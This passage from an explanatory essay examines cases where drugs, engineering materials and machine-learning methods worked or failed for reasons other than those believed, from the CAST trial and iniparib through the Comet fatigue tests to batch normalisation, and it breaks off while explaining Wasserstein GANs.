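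The trial did not show that the extra beats were harmless, because it measured only the drugs' total effect on the risk of death, including any effects besides suppressing the beats. The beats may have been merely a sign of damaged heart muscle, and the damage may have been what killed people. Or suppressing them may have done some good, but less than the harm from another effect of the drugs. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, suggested as one such effect that a drug might make the heart more likely to go into a fatal rhythm when its blood supply next failed. The investigators wrote that they did not know what had caused the extra deaths. Whatever the cause, the belief that these drugs protected patients by suppressing extra beats was false.

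The danger had been hard to see. The drug companies had found no sign of it in their records on more than 3,000 patients, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). When a patient dies suddenly a few months after a heart attack, the obvious explanation for a doctor is the heart attack rather than the drug. Even in CAST, people on the drugs had no more fainting or non-fatal heart failure than people on placebo, so even a doctor who was watching closely would have had little warning. The extra deaths became visible only when treated patients could be compared with a similar untreated group.

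An earlier trial had produced a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how, in 1980, researchers in Britain gave lorcainide, a related drug, to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47 others. Among the survivors whose hearts the researchers monitored in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But by then nine people on lorcainide had died, compared with only one on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats and pointed out that they had not designed the study to measure survival. They did not publish the results until 1993.

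Moricizine stayed in the trial after the other two drugs were dropped, because its early results looked no worse than placebo. In the second stage, CAST-II, 17 of 665 people died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. That stage ended early too. Beta blockers improve survival after a heart attack, and Maloney noted that this seemed to have nothing to do with suppressing extra beats. A doctor who chose drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could easily have preferred flecainide to a beta blocker.

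Some doctors think the profession has since extrapolated too far in the other direction. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that cardiologists took a result from people who had recently had heart attacks and applied it to people with thickened hearts, inherited heart muscle disease and other conditions that CAST never studied. The review may be right, but unless we know why flecainide killed people, we can't easily tell which other patients it would endanger. Avoiding the drug in doubtful cases at least does less harm than the original mistake, as long as patients have something else to take.

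### Iniparib, which hardly touched its target

Lemon juice worked even though the explanation for it was wrong. The explanation for the cancer drug iniparib was also wrong, but it is doubtful that the drug worked.

PARP is a family of enzymes that help cells repair their DNA. Triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form that lacks the three receptors most breast cancer drugs rely on, often has defects in another repair system. If a drug blocks PARP in such a tumour and chemotherapy then damages its DNA, the tumour should have no good way to repair the damage, while healthy cells can still use the other repair system. Researchers tested iniparib because they believed it blocked PARP.

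*Iniparib plus Chemotherapy in Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (O'Shaughnessy, Osborne and colleagues, 2011) describes a phase 2 trial, a mid-sized study that comes before a definitive test. The researchers randomly assigned 61 women to two standard chemotherapy drugs plus iniparib and 62 to the chemotherapy alone. Tumours shrank, or stayed stable for at least six months, in 56 per cent of the iniparib group and 34 per cent of the chemotherapy-only group. Median survival was 12.3 months with iniparib and 7.7 without. This was a striking result for women with so few options, and the company went ahead with a phase 3 trial.

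That trial enrolled 519 women. *Phase III study of iniparib plus gemcitabine and carboplatin* (O'Shaughnessy, Hellerstedt and colleagues, 2014) reports that the trial failed on both of its main measures. One was the hazard ratio for death, which is the death rate in the iniparib group divided by the rate in the other group, so a value below 1 favours the drug. It was 0.57 in the small trial and 0.88 in the large one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.12, so the data from the large trial were compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The cancer seemed to take a little longer to grow with iniparib, but the difference did not meet the standard that the researchers had set in advance.

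Meanwhile, chemists found that iniparib barely inhibits PARP, which was supposed to be how it worked. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* explains that the body turns the drug into a highly reactive substance that attaches to many different proteins, and says that the experiments showing this should have been done much earlier. Researchers had checked for PARP inhibition in patients' blood cells and used the results to help choose the dose. But according to *Tissue-Based Approaches to Study Pharmacodynamic Endpoints in Early Phase Oncology Clinical Trials*, nobody had published evidence that the drug inhibited PARP in a patient's tumour.

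Iniparib was not a PARP inhibitor, but that does not explain why it succeeded in the small trial and not in the large one, since the drug was the same in both. Chance is part of the reason. The small trial's confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.90 and overlaps the large trial's, so a true ratio of about 0.8 would fit both. If the drug's real effect was the same in the two trials, results at least that far apart would still occur about one time in ten. Companies also take drugs into phase 3 because the phase 2 results look good, so they tend to select results that were inflated by luck.

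The small trial's design may also have contributed to its result. Doctors and patients knew who was getting iniparib, and the doctors judged for themselves whether tumours had grown. Women in the chemotherapy-only group were somewhat sicker at the start, with 69 per cent having cancer in three or more organs compared with 57 per cent in the iniparib group. The researchers analysed the data several times without adjusting their statistics for the repeated analyses, and they had not originally planned to use survival as a measure. They disclosed all of this in their paper. But half of the women in the chemotherapy-only group switched to iniparib when their cancer progressed, which would have hidden some of the benefit if the drug had worked.

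The researchers also used the theory to interpret two results that could have come from a drug that does very little. Women on iniparib had hardly more side effects than the others, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested in 2011 that this might be because the drug targeted tumour cells with faulty DNA repair. Women who switched to iniparib late got almost no benefit, which the researchers compared to the weaker effect of olaparib, a real PARP inhibitor, in cancers that had become resistant to similar chemotherapy.

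After iniparib failed in phase 3, some people concluded that blocking PARP was a poor way to treat cancer, although the trial had not really tested the idea. The PARP inhibitor olaparib was later approved for ovarian cancer and for breast cancers with inherited repair defects. So a false claim about how a drug works can do harm even when the drug fails, by making people give up on a good idea. The claim can also persist after the drug has failed, as it did in a 2021 review, *Role of PARP in TNBC*, which still described iniparib as "the first potent PARP1 inhibitor".

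### Ten cancer drugs without their targets

A group led by Jason Sheltzer at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York found evidence that iniparib was not an isolated blunder. They began with MELK, a protein abundant in many tumours that dozens of papers had identified as essential to cancer cells. A drug that supposedly worked by blocking MELK was already in clinical trials. Sheltzer's group disabled the gene for MELK in 13 cancer cell lines and reported in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* that all of them grew perfectly well without the protein.

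The earlier papers had mostly relied on RNA interference, which blocks a gene's instructions before the cell can use them to make a protein. This technique can silence other genes by accident, and if one of those is essential, the cell dies and the researcher attributes the death to the wrong gene. Sheltzer's group used CRISPR, which is more precise and cuts the gene itself. Researchers had also used the drugs themselves as evidence that the targets mattered, which is circular if the drugs have other effects.

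Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, extended the test to ten drugs in clinical trials. They removed the protein that each drug supposedly acted on from cancer cells, then added the drug. If a drug kills cells by blocking a protein, cells without that protein should survive. But all ten drugs killed the altered cells as well as they killed ordinary ones. The cancer cells also turned out not to need the supposed target proteins to grow, so blocking those proteins would not have slowed their growth much.

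All ten drugs do kill cancer cells in a dish, so the test left the claim about their effect intact. But it removed the reason for expecting them to kill tumours while sparing healthy tissue, or to work best in patients whose tumours contained a lot of the target protein. According to Medical Xpress' *Cancer drugs don't always work as intended, researchers warn* (2019), the trials of these drugs involved about 1,000 patients.

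Knowing that a drug doesn't work through one protein leaves thousands of others. To find the right one, Lin and colleagues took OTS964, a drug that supposedly blocked a protein called PBK, and let the cancer cells identify its target. The method has four steps:

1. Expose a large number of cancer cells to a dose of the drug that kills nearly all of them. Cancer cells mutate readily, so a few may happen to carry a change that protects them.
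2. Grow the survivors into colonies and read their genes, looking for a gene that has changed in colony after colony.
3. Put that same change into fresh cells that have never met the drug. This is necessary because the survivors may carry many mutations that do nothing.
4. Add the drug again. If the fresh cells now survive, the mutation is enough to protect them.

Every resistant colony had a mutation in the gene for CDK11, a protein that helps to control how cells process their genetic instructions, and putting the mutation into fresh cells made them resistant too. One version of the mutation changed a single building block of the protein, which stopped the drug from blocking it but left it able to do its job. Cancer cells die without CDK11, so deleting the gene, as the group had done with the other targets, would have killed the cells and shown nothing about the drug.

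Later work makes it very unlikely that the mutation protects cells indirectly, for instance by helping them pump the drug out. Julian, Crozier and colleagues note in *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers* (2025) that other researchers have since worked out the structure of OTS964 attached to CDK11. In their own tests, a low concentration of the drug blocked 72 per cent of the CDK11 in a cell extract and had no significant effect on any other protein of the same broad type.

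OTS964 is now being studied as a CDK11 inhibitor. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney*, published in January 2026, reports that it extended the median survival of mice with a rare childhood cancer from 37 days to 46.5. The researchers kept the dose low because higher doses were known to damage the bone marrow. Julian and colleagues developed a new CDK11 inhibitor that can be taken by mouth, and bred mice in which they could tell whether a side effect came from blocking CDK11 or from something else. Much of the harm came from blocking CDK11, which healthy tissue also needs, so a more selective CDK11 inhibitor would still be toxic. A chemist who believed the old explanation might have spent years redesigning OTS964 to hit PBK more selectively.

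The ten drugs do not show how common such errors are, because Sheltzer's group did not choose them at random from all the drugs in development. The group also acknowledged, according to the medical news service MDedge, that it had used long-established cancer cell lines, which can behave differently from tumours in people. Lin and colleagues note that 97 per cent of the uses for which companies test cancer drugs never win approval, and suggest that better checks on mechanisms might spare some patients a useless trial. That is plausible, but drugs with the right mechanism also fail, and nobody knows how many of the failures a wrong mechanism caused.

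### Lithium, where the wrong idea did little harm

Doctors still use lithium salts to treat bipolar disorder, but the Australian psychiatrist who introduced them, John Cade, was following a mistaken theory. In the 1940s he suspected that mania came from a poison that the body made and passed in the urine. He injected guinea pigs with urine from his patients, and urine from people with mania seemed to him especially deadly. He thought uric acid might be making the urine more toxic. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he tested the idea with lithium urate, a salt of uric acid that dissolves easily.

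The guinea pigs did better than Cade expected, and he wondered whether the lithium was protecting them. He injected lithium carbonate without uric acid, and the animals became sluggish and stopped reacting when he turned them on their backs. He took lithium himself to see whether it was safe, then gave it to ten people with mania and reported in 1949 that all of them had improved. The guinea pigs may have been suffering from lithium poisoning, in which case Cade misinterpreted even the observation that led him to try the drug on people.

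Psychiatrists gave up Cade's uric acid theory but kept using lithium. A Danish group led by Mogens Schou tested it against placebo in the early 1950s, and later trials confirmed that it reduces mania and helps to prevent relapses. How it does so is still uncertain, but doctors can prescribe it without knowing. A few researchers have since treated mania with a drug that lowers uric acid, with mixed results, so Cade's theory may have been partly right.

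Lithium did hurt people, because the effective dose is close to the poisonous one. Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950. The danger had nothing to do with uric acid, and doctors learned to control it by measuring lithium levels in the blood. They also judged the treatment by whether patients' mania got better, not by a surrogate outcome, and they kept giving the same substance Cade had used. If they had believed his theory strongly enough to replace lithium with something else that dissolved uric acid, they would have repeated the Navy's mistake with limes.

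Lithium gets less attention than scurvy or CAST in discussions of false explanations, so the famous cases are a misleading sample. Suppose that 1,000 treatments rest on false explanations and 20 of them lead to disaster. If historians write about 15 of the disasters and only 5 of the 980 harmless cases, three-quarters of the published examples will be disasters, although the true rate is 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be calculated because nobody has a list of all the treatments that work for unknown or mistaken reasons. Doctors and philosophers disagree about how much weight mechanisms should carry in medicine, and a collection of memorable failures cannot settle that.

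The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because a false explanation becomes famous only after somebody has exposed it. Without a placebo group, doctors would have attributed the deaths in CAST to ordinary heart disease. Other treatments may be doing similar harm unnoticed now, in patients who were expected to do badly anyway.

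## What happened with ship hulls, alloys, aircraft and concrete?

Engineers can run tests that doctors can't, such as loading a spare part until it breaks or leaving two sheets of metal in the same harbour to compare them. They have still misjudged why things worked, or used them without knowing why. Often their tests were good, but the failure came from something they had not tested.

### Davy's protectors

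In the 1820s the Royal Navy's wooden warships were covered with copper sheets below the waterline. The copper kept out wood-boring worms and kept off the weeds and barnacles that slow a ship. But seawater ate holes in it, and the Navy asked the chemist Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, to find out why.

Most people blamed the corrosion on impure copper. In January 1824, Davy's *On the Corrosion of Copper Sheeting by Sea Water* reported that a specimen that seemed perfectly pure had corroded faster than one containing other metals. Davy also found that copper did not corrode in seawater without air, so oxygen had to be involved.

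In modern terms, a copper atom that dissolves leaves electrons behind in the sheet, and oxygen in the water takes them up. Zinc and iron give up electrons more readily than copper. If a piece of zinc touches the sheet, its electrons flow through the copper to the oxygen, so the zinc dissolves instead of the copper. Davy didn't know about electrons, but he reasoned that copper could react with seawater only in a positive electrical state, and that contact with another metal would make it negative. A piece of zinc as large as a pea protected forty or fifty square inches of copper, wherever on the sheet he put it. Navies still fit zinc blocks to their ships on the same principle, as Ackland, Dylejko and Büchler point out in a bicentenary reassessment of Davy's work.

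So Davy was right that his "protectors" stopped corrosion, and mostly right about how. He then extrapolated, hoping they would also keep hulls clean, since "negative electricity cannot be supposed favourable to animal or vegetable life". He had carefully worked out why copper corrodes but had not yet asked why marine growth stays off it.

Copper keeps growth off a hull by dissolving. The dissolved metal poisons small organisms that try to settle, which is why shipowners later turned to paints that leach copper, as the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution explains. A protector that stops the corrosion also stops the release of this poison, and it lets a chalky crust form on the copper. When oxygen takes up electrons at the copper's surface, the water there becomes alkaline, and compounds of calcium and magnesium come out of the seawater to form the crust. Weeds and shellfish can then grip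 the crust without touching the copper.

Davy saw this happen within months. In June 1824, his *Additional Experiments and Observations on the Application of Electrical Combinations* described two boats in Portsmouth harbour whose copper was fitted with zinc or iron bands about 1/35 of its area. The boats stayed clean for many weeks, then grew a white crust on which weeds took hold. Ackland and colleagues report that when the bands were less than about 1/150 of the copper's area, the copper dissolved slightly and stayed clean. That December, Simon Goodrich, the Navy Board's mechanist, drafted a letter to Davy from Portsmouth reporting oysters on one of the experimental boats.

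By June 1825 Davy had most of the explanation. In *Further Researches on the Preservation of Metals by Electro-Chemical Means* he wrote that copper keeps a hull clean by dissolving, which constantly wears away its surface. He denied that poison played a part, because weeds grew on the poisonous lead compounds that formed on a ship's lead fittings. But his observation did not rule poison out, because those compounds cling to the metal, and a poison that may do a barnacle little harm in the crust could kill it when dissolved in the water.

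Results at sea were mixed. Newspapers reported that HMS *Samarang* had come home from Nova Scotia covered in weeds and barnacles, but Davy inspected her at Portsmouth and found the copper almost clean, with a little growth around the iron at her stern and more on the lead at her bow. Of five Liverpool merchant ships with more iron than he recommended, two came back clean, one nearly clean, and two with barnacles, all with sound copper. Davy looked forward to finding growth on the *Howe*, a large warship that had lain at Sheerness for fifteen months with plenty of iron, because a clean hull would have meant that her copper was corroding.

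The Admiralty ended the project on 19 July 1825. Ackland and colleagues argue that it gave up too soon, since Davy knew about the fouling and was learning how to limit it. Perhaps he would have found a useful compromise, especially for ships that seldom lay still. But on a ship at anchor, copper stayed clean because it was dissolving, so any protector that stopped the copper from wearing away would also let it foul.

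### Duralumin

For thirteen years nobody had a theory of why duralumin was strong. It is an alloy of aluminium with about 4 per cent copper and a little magnesium and manganese. According to *Age Hardening of Aluminium*, the German metallurgist Alfred Wilm was studying the effects of adding copper and other metals to aluminium in 1906. He found that if he heated such an alloy and quenched it in water, it kept hardening for days at room temperature.

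Zeppelin's engineers began using the alloy in 1911. Advanced Materials & Processes (2015) reports that Germany built nearly 100 of the airships with duralumin frames while the hardening was still a complete mystery. The builders could follow Wilm's recipe and test the metal's strength without knowing why it hardened, much as doctors gave cinchona bark for fevers without knowing what was in it. The lack of an explanation seems to have done the airships no harm.

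In 1919 three researchers at the US Bureau of Standards proposed an explanation. Merica, Waltenberg and Scott, in *Heat Treatment of Duralumin*, started from the fact that hot aluminium can hold more copper in solution than cold aluminium. The process, as they saw it, had three stages:

1. At about 500 °C the copper spreads through the solid metal.
2. Quenching cools the metal so fast that the copper has no time to separate out, and more of it stays dissolved than cold aluminium can normally hold.
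3. Over the following days the surplus gathers into particles of a copper-aluminium compound, CuAl<sub>2</sub>, too small to see under a microscope.

Later work explained why this hardens the metal. Metal bends when layers of its atoms slip past one another, and tiny, closely spaced particles hinder this slipping. If the particles grow too large, they become fewer and further apart, and the metal softens again.

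One of Merica and colleagues' alloys scored 17 on a hardness scale after slow cooling, 16 straight after quenching and 35 after eight days of ageing, so quenching alone had not hardened it. Freshly quenched metal also gave off heat when they warmed it to about 250 °C, while fully aged metal gave off little or none, which suggested that the same change had already taken place during ageing. But they could see no difference between the two under the microscope. Their theory also did not explain why magnesium, which had no effect on its own, made the copper so much more effective.

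The theory was most useful for finding new alloys. Metallurgists could look for any metal in which an added element dissolves better hot than cold. Coriell writes in *Precipitation Hardening of Metal Alloys* that researchers had found only one other age-hardening alloy system between Wilm's discovery and 1919. By 1932 Merica could list more than a hundred combinations, based on fourteen metals. These alloys are better evidence for the theory than duralumin's strength, because they could have failed to harden. In 1938 André Guinier in France and George Preston in Britain independently used X-rays to detect the first particles to form. They were thin clusters of copper atoms rather than ordinary CuAl<sub>2</sub>, so the 1919 theory had led metallurgists to new alloys despite being wrong about the details.

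Duralumin's problem was corrosion. *Duralumin and Its Corrosion* (Nelson, 1927) says that early advocates classed it with the metals that stay bright in any weather, but that reports then came in of parts deteriorating quickly. *Corrosion Embrittlement of Duralumin. I. Practical Aspects of the Problem* (Rawdon, 1928) describes sheet from an aeroplane's wing that had spent two years by the sea at a naval air station in Virginia. The sheet had once been strong enough to walk on, but a person could now push a finger through it.

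Engineers were used to rust, which corrodes a metal from the outside and leaves the rest sound. Duralumin could corrode that way too. Rawdon left a strip in hydrofluoric acid for half an hour, and it lost about a sixth of its thickness, but the remaining metal was nearly as strong for its size as before and stretched as far before breaking. The wing had corroded differently, inwards along the boundaries between the metal's crystals, or grains, which could weaken a sheet without making it look any worse. A varnished sheet left outdoors for eight months broke at 48,600 pounds per square inch, when the specification required 55,000, and stretched by only 6.5 per cent before breaking instead of the required 18.

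When duralumin cools too slowly, its copper compound forms first along the grain boundaries. This takes copper from a strip of metal on either side, which then corrodes more easily than the rest of the grain. In salt water the strip dissolves first and protects the rest of the grain, as Davy's zinc protected copper, but the strip also holds the metal together.

Manufacturers at first doubted there was a problem, but they all found it when they looked, even in a sheet that had spent several years in an office desk. Rawdon suggests that the aircraft of the First World War gave no warning because most became obsolete before the damage was serious or before anyone detected it.

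Merica and colleagues had advised in 1919 quenching duralumin in boiling water, which gave slightly better strength and less risk of cracking. They were right about the properties they measured. But Rawdon's 1928 paper, *Corrosion Embrittlement of Duralumin. IV. The Use of Protective Coatings*, describes quenching sheet in hot water on purpose to make it corrode between the grains. Knerr's *Quenching of Alclad Sheet in Oil* (1930) also ranks cold water ahead of boiling water, and boiling water ahead of oil, for resistance to salt spray. The 1919 advice cannot explain all the damage, because much of the brittle sheet first examined in Washington came from Germany. Aircraft makers went on using duralumin, and manufacturers learned to quench it in cold water and cover the sheet with a thin layer of pure aluminium, which does not corrode between its grains.

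### The Comet fatigue test

The de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. It flew so high that its cabin had to be kept at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference its designers called *P*. Every flight pressurised the cabin and then released the pressure. Metal that easily carries a load once may crack after carrying it thousands of times. Engineers call this fatigue. A tiny crack starts where the stress is highest, grows a little with each cycle, and eventually leaves too little metal to carry the load. In a pressurised cabin, the stress is highest near the corners of windows and hatches, because the tension in the skin has to pass around these openings.

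De Havilland designed the cabin to hold 2.5*P* and tested a front section of it at up to 2*P*. The company believed that a cabin undamaged by such a test would not fail from fatigue at *P*. It then fatigue-tested the same section, and the skin lasted about 18,000 cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window. That was far more than the number of flights a Comet would make in its working life.

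On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Investigators found no clear cause, and the airline made dozens of changes, mostly to guard against fire and engine failure, before flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough then put a third Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate flights. Engineers there used water because it hardly compresses, so a cabin that bursts in the tank does not explode and destroy the evidence.

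| Cabin | Highest earlier test pressure | Cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2*P* | About 18,000 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1.33*P* | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 1.33*P* | 900 |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | 1.33*P* | About 3,060, including 1,230 or so in flight |

The test section lasted fourteen times as long as the Elba aircraft and twenty times as long as the other. Farnborough explained that the earlier overloads had strengthened it against fatigue. To see how, suppose, with simplified numbers, that pressure *P* produces a stress of 40 thousand pounds per square inch at the corner of a window, and that the metal there begins to stretch permanently at 60. At 2*P* the stress would be 80, but the metal stretches and the stress stays at 60. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched patch, which is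 now too big for its space. The patch's stress falls by the full 80, from 60 to −20, which is a compression of 20.

The next time the cabin reaches *P*, the stress at the corner rises from −20 to 20. In an ordinary cabin, it rises from 0 to 40 on every flight. Both increases are 40, but cracks grow mainly while the metal is in tension, so the overloaded corner lasts much longer. De Havilland also tested every Comet before delivery, but only to 1.33*P*. In this example, that produces a stress of about 53, which is too low to stretch the metal and so provides no protection.

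Real metal does not change so abruptly at a single stress, and apparently identical parts can differ several-fold in fatigue life, so the overload may not explain the whole gap. The company had also underestimated the stress. It had calculated about 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but Farnborough's gauges indicated more than 40,000, in an alloy that broke at about 65,000. Reusing the section must have seemed cautious, since most people would expect earlier overloads to weaken it. Anyone who believed that would have taken 18,000 cycles as an underestimate of the aircraft's fatigue life.

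### High-alumina cement

High-alumina cement gets as strong in about a day as ordinary Portland cement does in about four weeks. After the Second World War, British factories used it to make concrete roof and floor beams because they could empty a mould and refill it the next day.

Cement sets by combining with water to form crystals that lock together. In high-alumina cement the first crystals to form are not the most stable ones, and over time they turn into others, a change that engineers call conversion. For the main type of crystal it is:

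$$3\,(\mathrm{CaO\cdot Al_2O_3\cdot 10H_2O}) \rightarrow \mathrm{3CaO\cdot Al_2O_3\cdot 6H_2O} + 2\,(\mathrm{Al_2O_3\cdot 3H_2O}) + 18\,\mathrm{H_2O}$$

The new crystals are denser than the old ones and, judging by their densities, take up slightly less than half the space. The beam stays the same size, so the rest of that space becomes pores full of water, and the concrete becomes weaker and easier for other chemicals to penetrate.

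Engineers had known about conversion for decades but believed it was a serious danger only where concrete was both warm and damp. They thought that if a factory used little water in the mix and kept the beams cool while they hardened, and the beams then went into an ordinary dry building, conversion would be too slow, or weaken the concrete too little, to matter. The British code of practice for precast concrete allowed the cement under these conditions. West Germany had stopped using the cement for load-bearing structures in 1962 after failures there, and the engineer Adam Neville warned British colleagues in 1963 that the precautions might not be enough.

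The belief was partly true. Cold does slow conversion. A dry mix also leaves some cement unreacted, which can later combine with the water that conversion releases and fill some of the pores. But conversion also happens at room temperature, and it can be nearly complete within a building's lifetime. The cement gives off its heat quickly as it sets, so a thick beam could heat up in the mould, and factories did not always keep to a dry mix. Crushing a sample a day or a month after casting would show excellent strength but give little indication of the concrete's strength ten years later.

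In June 1973 the roof of the assembly hall at the Camden School for Girls in London collapsed at night, when the hall was empty. In February 1974 part of the roof over a school swimming pool in Stepney, also in London, collapsed. Nobody died in either accident. At Stepney the concrete had converted, and sulphates had then attacked it in the warm, damp air. Conversion had weakened the beams at Camden too, but investigators blamed much of the collapse on the ledges under the beams' ends, which were too narrow.

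The government warned against using the cement in structures and had owners check tens of thousands of buildings. The great majority were safe. In many of them the concrete had converted as thoroughly as at Stepney, but it had stayed dry and was stronger than it needed to be.

### Safety factors

That spare strength came from the safety factor, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the load its designer expects. Engineers use safety factors because concrete varies from batch to batch, people overload floors, and calculations are incomplete. A safety factor can therefore protect against a mechanism nobody has thought of, provided that the mechanism reduces strength or adds load. If a beam has a factor of 2.5 and conversion halves its strength, the factor falls to 1.25 and the beam can still carry the expected load.

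The same margin doesn't stop a beam from slipping off its ledge. That depends on the width of the ledge and whether anything ties the beam to the wall, and doubling the strength of the concrete changes neither. For Davy's copper, extra protection made things worse, because a larger piece of iron preserved more of the copper but let more weed grow. Thickness did help with duralumin. Rawdon found thick-walled tubes almost unharmed on aircraft whose thin sheet was ruined, because corrosion starting at the surface had further to go in the tubes.

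The Comet's margin was on pressure, and the cabin failed through repetition. A common rule of thumb for fatigue is

$$N = C\,S^{-m}$$

where *N* is the number of cycles that a part survives, *S* is the stress in each cycle, and *C* and *m* depend on the material and the shape of the part. If *m* is 5, a stress one and a half times the designer's estimate divides the life by 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or between seven and eight. The cabin could pass a single test at 2*P* and still have a short life. A higher safety factor on pressure would have lowered the stress and so lengthened the life, but the test at 2*P* gave no idea by how much.

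Engineers can instead put the margin on the number of cycles, dividing a test specimen's life by some factor to set how long an aircraft may fly. This allows for variation between specimens. But if de Havilland had divided its 18,000 cycles by ten, it would still have allowed 1,800 flights, more than either lost aircraft had made. Such a factor only works if the specimen has the same history as the product.

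After the Comet, designers increasingly tried to build aircraft that could survive a broken part. They gave loads a second path through the structure, added strips to stop cracks from spreading, and scheduled inspections often enough that inspectors should find a crack before it became dangerous. None of this requires knowing what will start a crack, but inspectors have to be able to see it. Rawdon had already rejected inspection as the answer for duralumin, because corrosion could spread beneath a surface that looked sound. He wanted engineers to find the cause of the corrosion and prevent it.

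## Which machine-learning methods worked for reasons other than those given?

Machine-learning researchers can test an explanation more easily than Rawdon or the engineers at Farnborough could. They can train the same neural network twice, changing only the part that is supposed to matter, and compare the results. But researchers quickly adopt methods that raise scores, sometimes years before anyone makes that comparison.

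### Batch normalisation

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes its activations from those of the layer before. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer measures the network's error (the loss) on a small batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the change.

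Batch normalisation is an extra operation inside the network. Suppose that one activation takes the values *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>m</sub> on the *m* examples in a batch, with mean μ and variance σ². The operation replaces each value with

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β during training. If four images give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, and the fraction comes to about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer doubled all four values, the fraction would stay the same.

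Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalisation and attributed its success to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. When training changes an early layer, the inputs to every later layer change too, so the later layers must keep readjusting. Normalising keeps the mean and variance of those inputs steady. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the values of a typical activation drifted less with normalisation, and the network learned faster. This result fitted the explanation but did not show that the steadier inputs caused the faster learning.

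With batch normalisation, an image classifier reached its old accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. Normalisation alone cut the number of steps from 31 million to 13.3 million, and the rest of the reduction came after Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold and made several other changes. Without normalisation, the same increase in the learning rate sent the network's parameters to infinity. In hindsight, this was a better clue to why normalisation worked than the drifting activations were.

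Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalisation helps by keeping layers' inputs steady. They trained an image classifier without normalisation, with it, and with random noise added immediately after each normalisation. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so the noisy network's layers had less steady inputs than the plain network's. If steady inputs were the reason normalisation helped, the noisy network should have trained badly. Instead it trained almost as well as the normalised network and much better than the plain one.

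Santurkar and colleagues also compared each layer's gradient before and after an update to the layers below it, in case the mean and variance were the wrong things to measure. If normalisation reduced the need to readjust, it should have made the two gradients more alike, but it often made them less alike. In a simplified 25-layer network, the two gradients were nearly the same without normalisation and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalised version trained far better.

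The 2018 paper *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* argued that normalisation helps by making the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope only at the network's current parameters, and the slope may be different after a long step. With normalisation the slope changes more gradually, so longer steps are safe. Other ways of rescaling the activations helped about as much, even though some of them made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network without normalisation.

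Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, also concluded that the benefit came mainly from larger steps. Without normalisation, their 110-layer network needed a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, and about 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165. At the lower rate, the normalised network did no better than the unnormalised one. They thought normalisation worked by stopping activations from growing out of control in the deeper layers. Normalising only at the very end of the network gave about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy.

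These two accounts are compatible, but they don't fully explain why normalised networks also do better on new data. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) says the reason is still unclear and proposes that each normalisation limits how sharply the network's output can change, with the limits multiplying from layer to layer. Santurkar and colleagues also argued in 2018 that normalisation lets training start closer to a solution, but *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gives a counterexample.

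The original explanation did not predict that small batches would cause problems. If a batch contains two examples and an activation has one value for each, the fraction in the formula is always 1 for the larger value and −1 for the smaller, whatever the network computed (ignoring ε). The mean and variance are then constant, but nearly all the information about the size of the values is lost. Image networks usually pool values from many positions in each picture, so they lose less. Even so, Yuxin Wu and Kaiming He reported in 2018 that the error rate of one standard classifier rose from 23.6 per cent with 32 images per processor to 34.7 per cent with two. With their alternative, which normalises each image separately, the error rate stayed at about 24 per cent. Ioffe and Szegedy had noticed that the result for one example depended on the others in its batch, but they considered this an advantage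 because it seemed to help the network generalise.

The mistaken explanation otherwise did little harm. Engineers kept batch normalisation because their networks trained better with it, and they could see when it failed. Most language models now normalise each word's activations separately, so the normalisation does not depend on batch size.

### Wasserstein GANs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Early GANs were hard to train. In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and two colleagues proposed a version based on the Wasserstein distance. If we picture two probability distributions as heaps of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it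 moves. Some older measures give the same value for any two heaps that do not overlap, however far apart, so they cannot be used to tell which way to move one heap to bring it closer to the other. The Wasserstein distance gets smaller as the heaps get closer.

The second network, called the critic, is supposed to estimate this distance using the formula

$$W(P,Q) = \max_f\,\big(E_P[f(x)] - E_Q[f(x)]\big)$$

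where *P* is the distribution of real images, *Q* is the distribution of generated ones, and *f* is the score that the critic gives an image. The difference between the scores of two images may not exceed the distance between the images. According to the theory, the generator improves because the critic measures the distance well and training reduces it.

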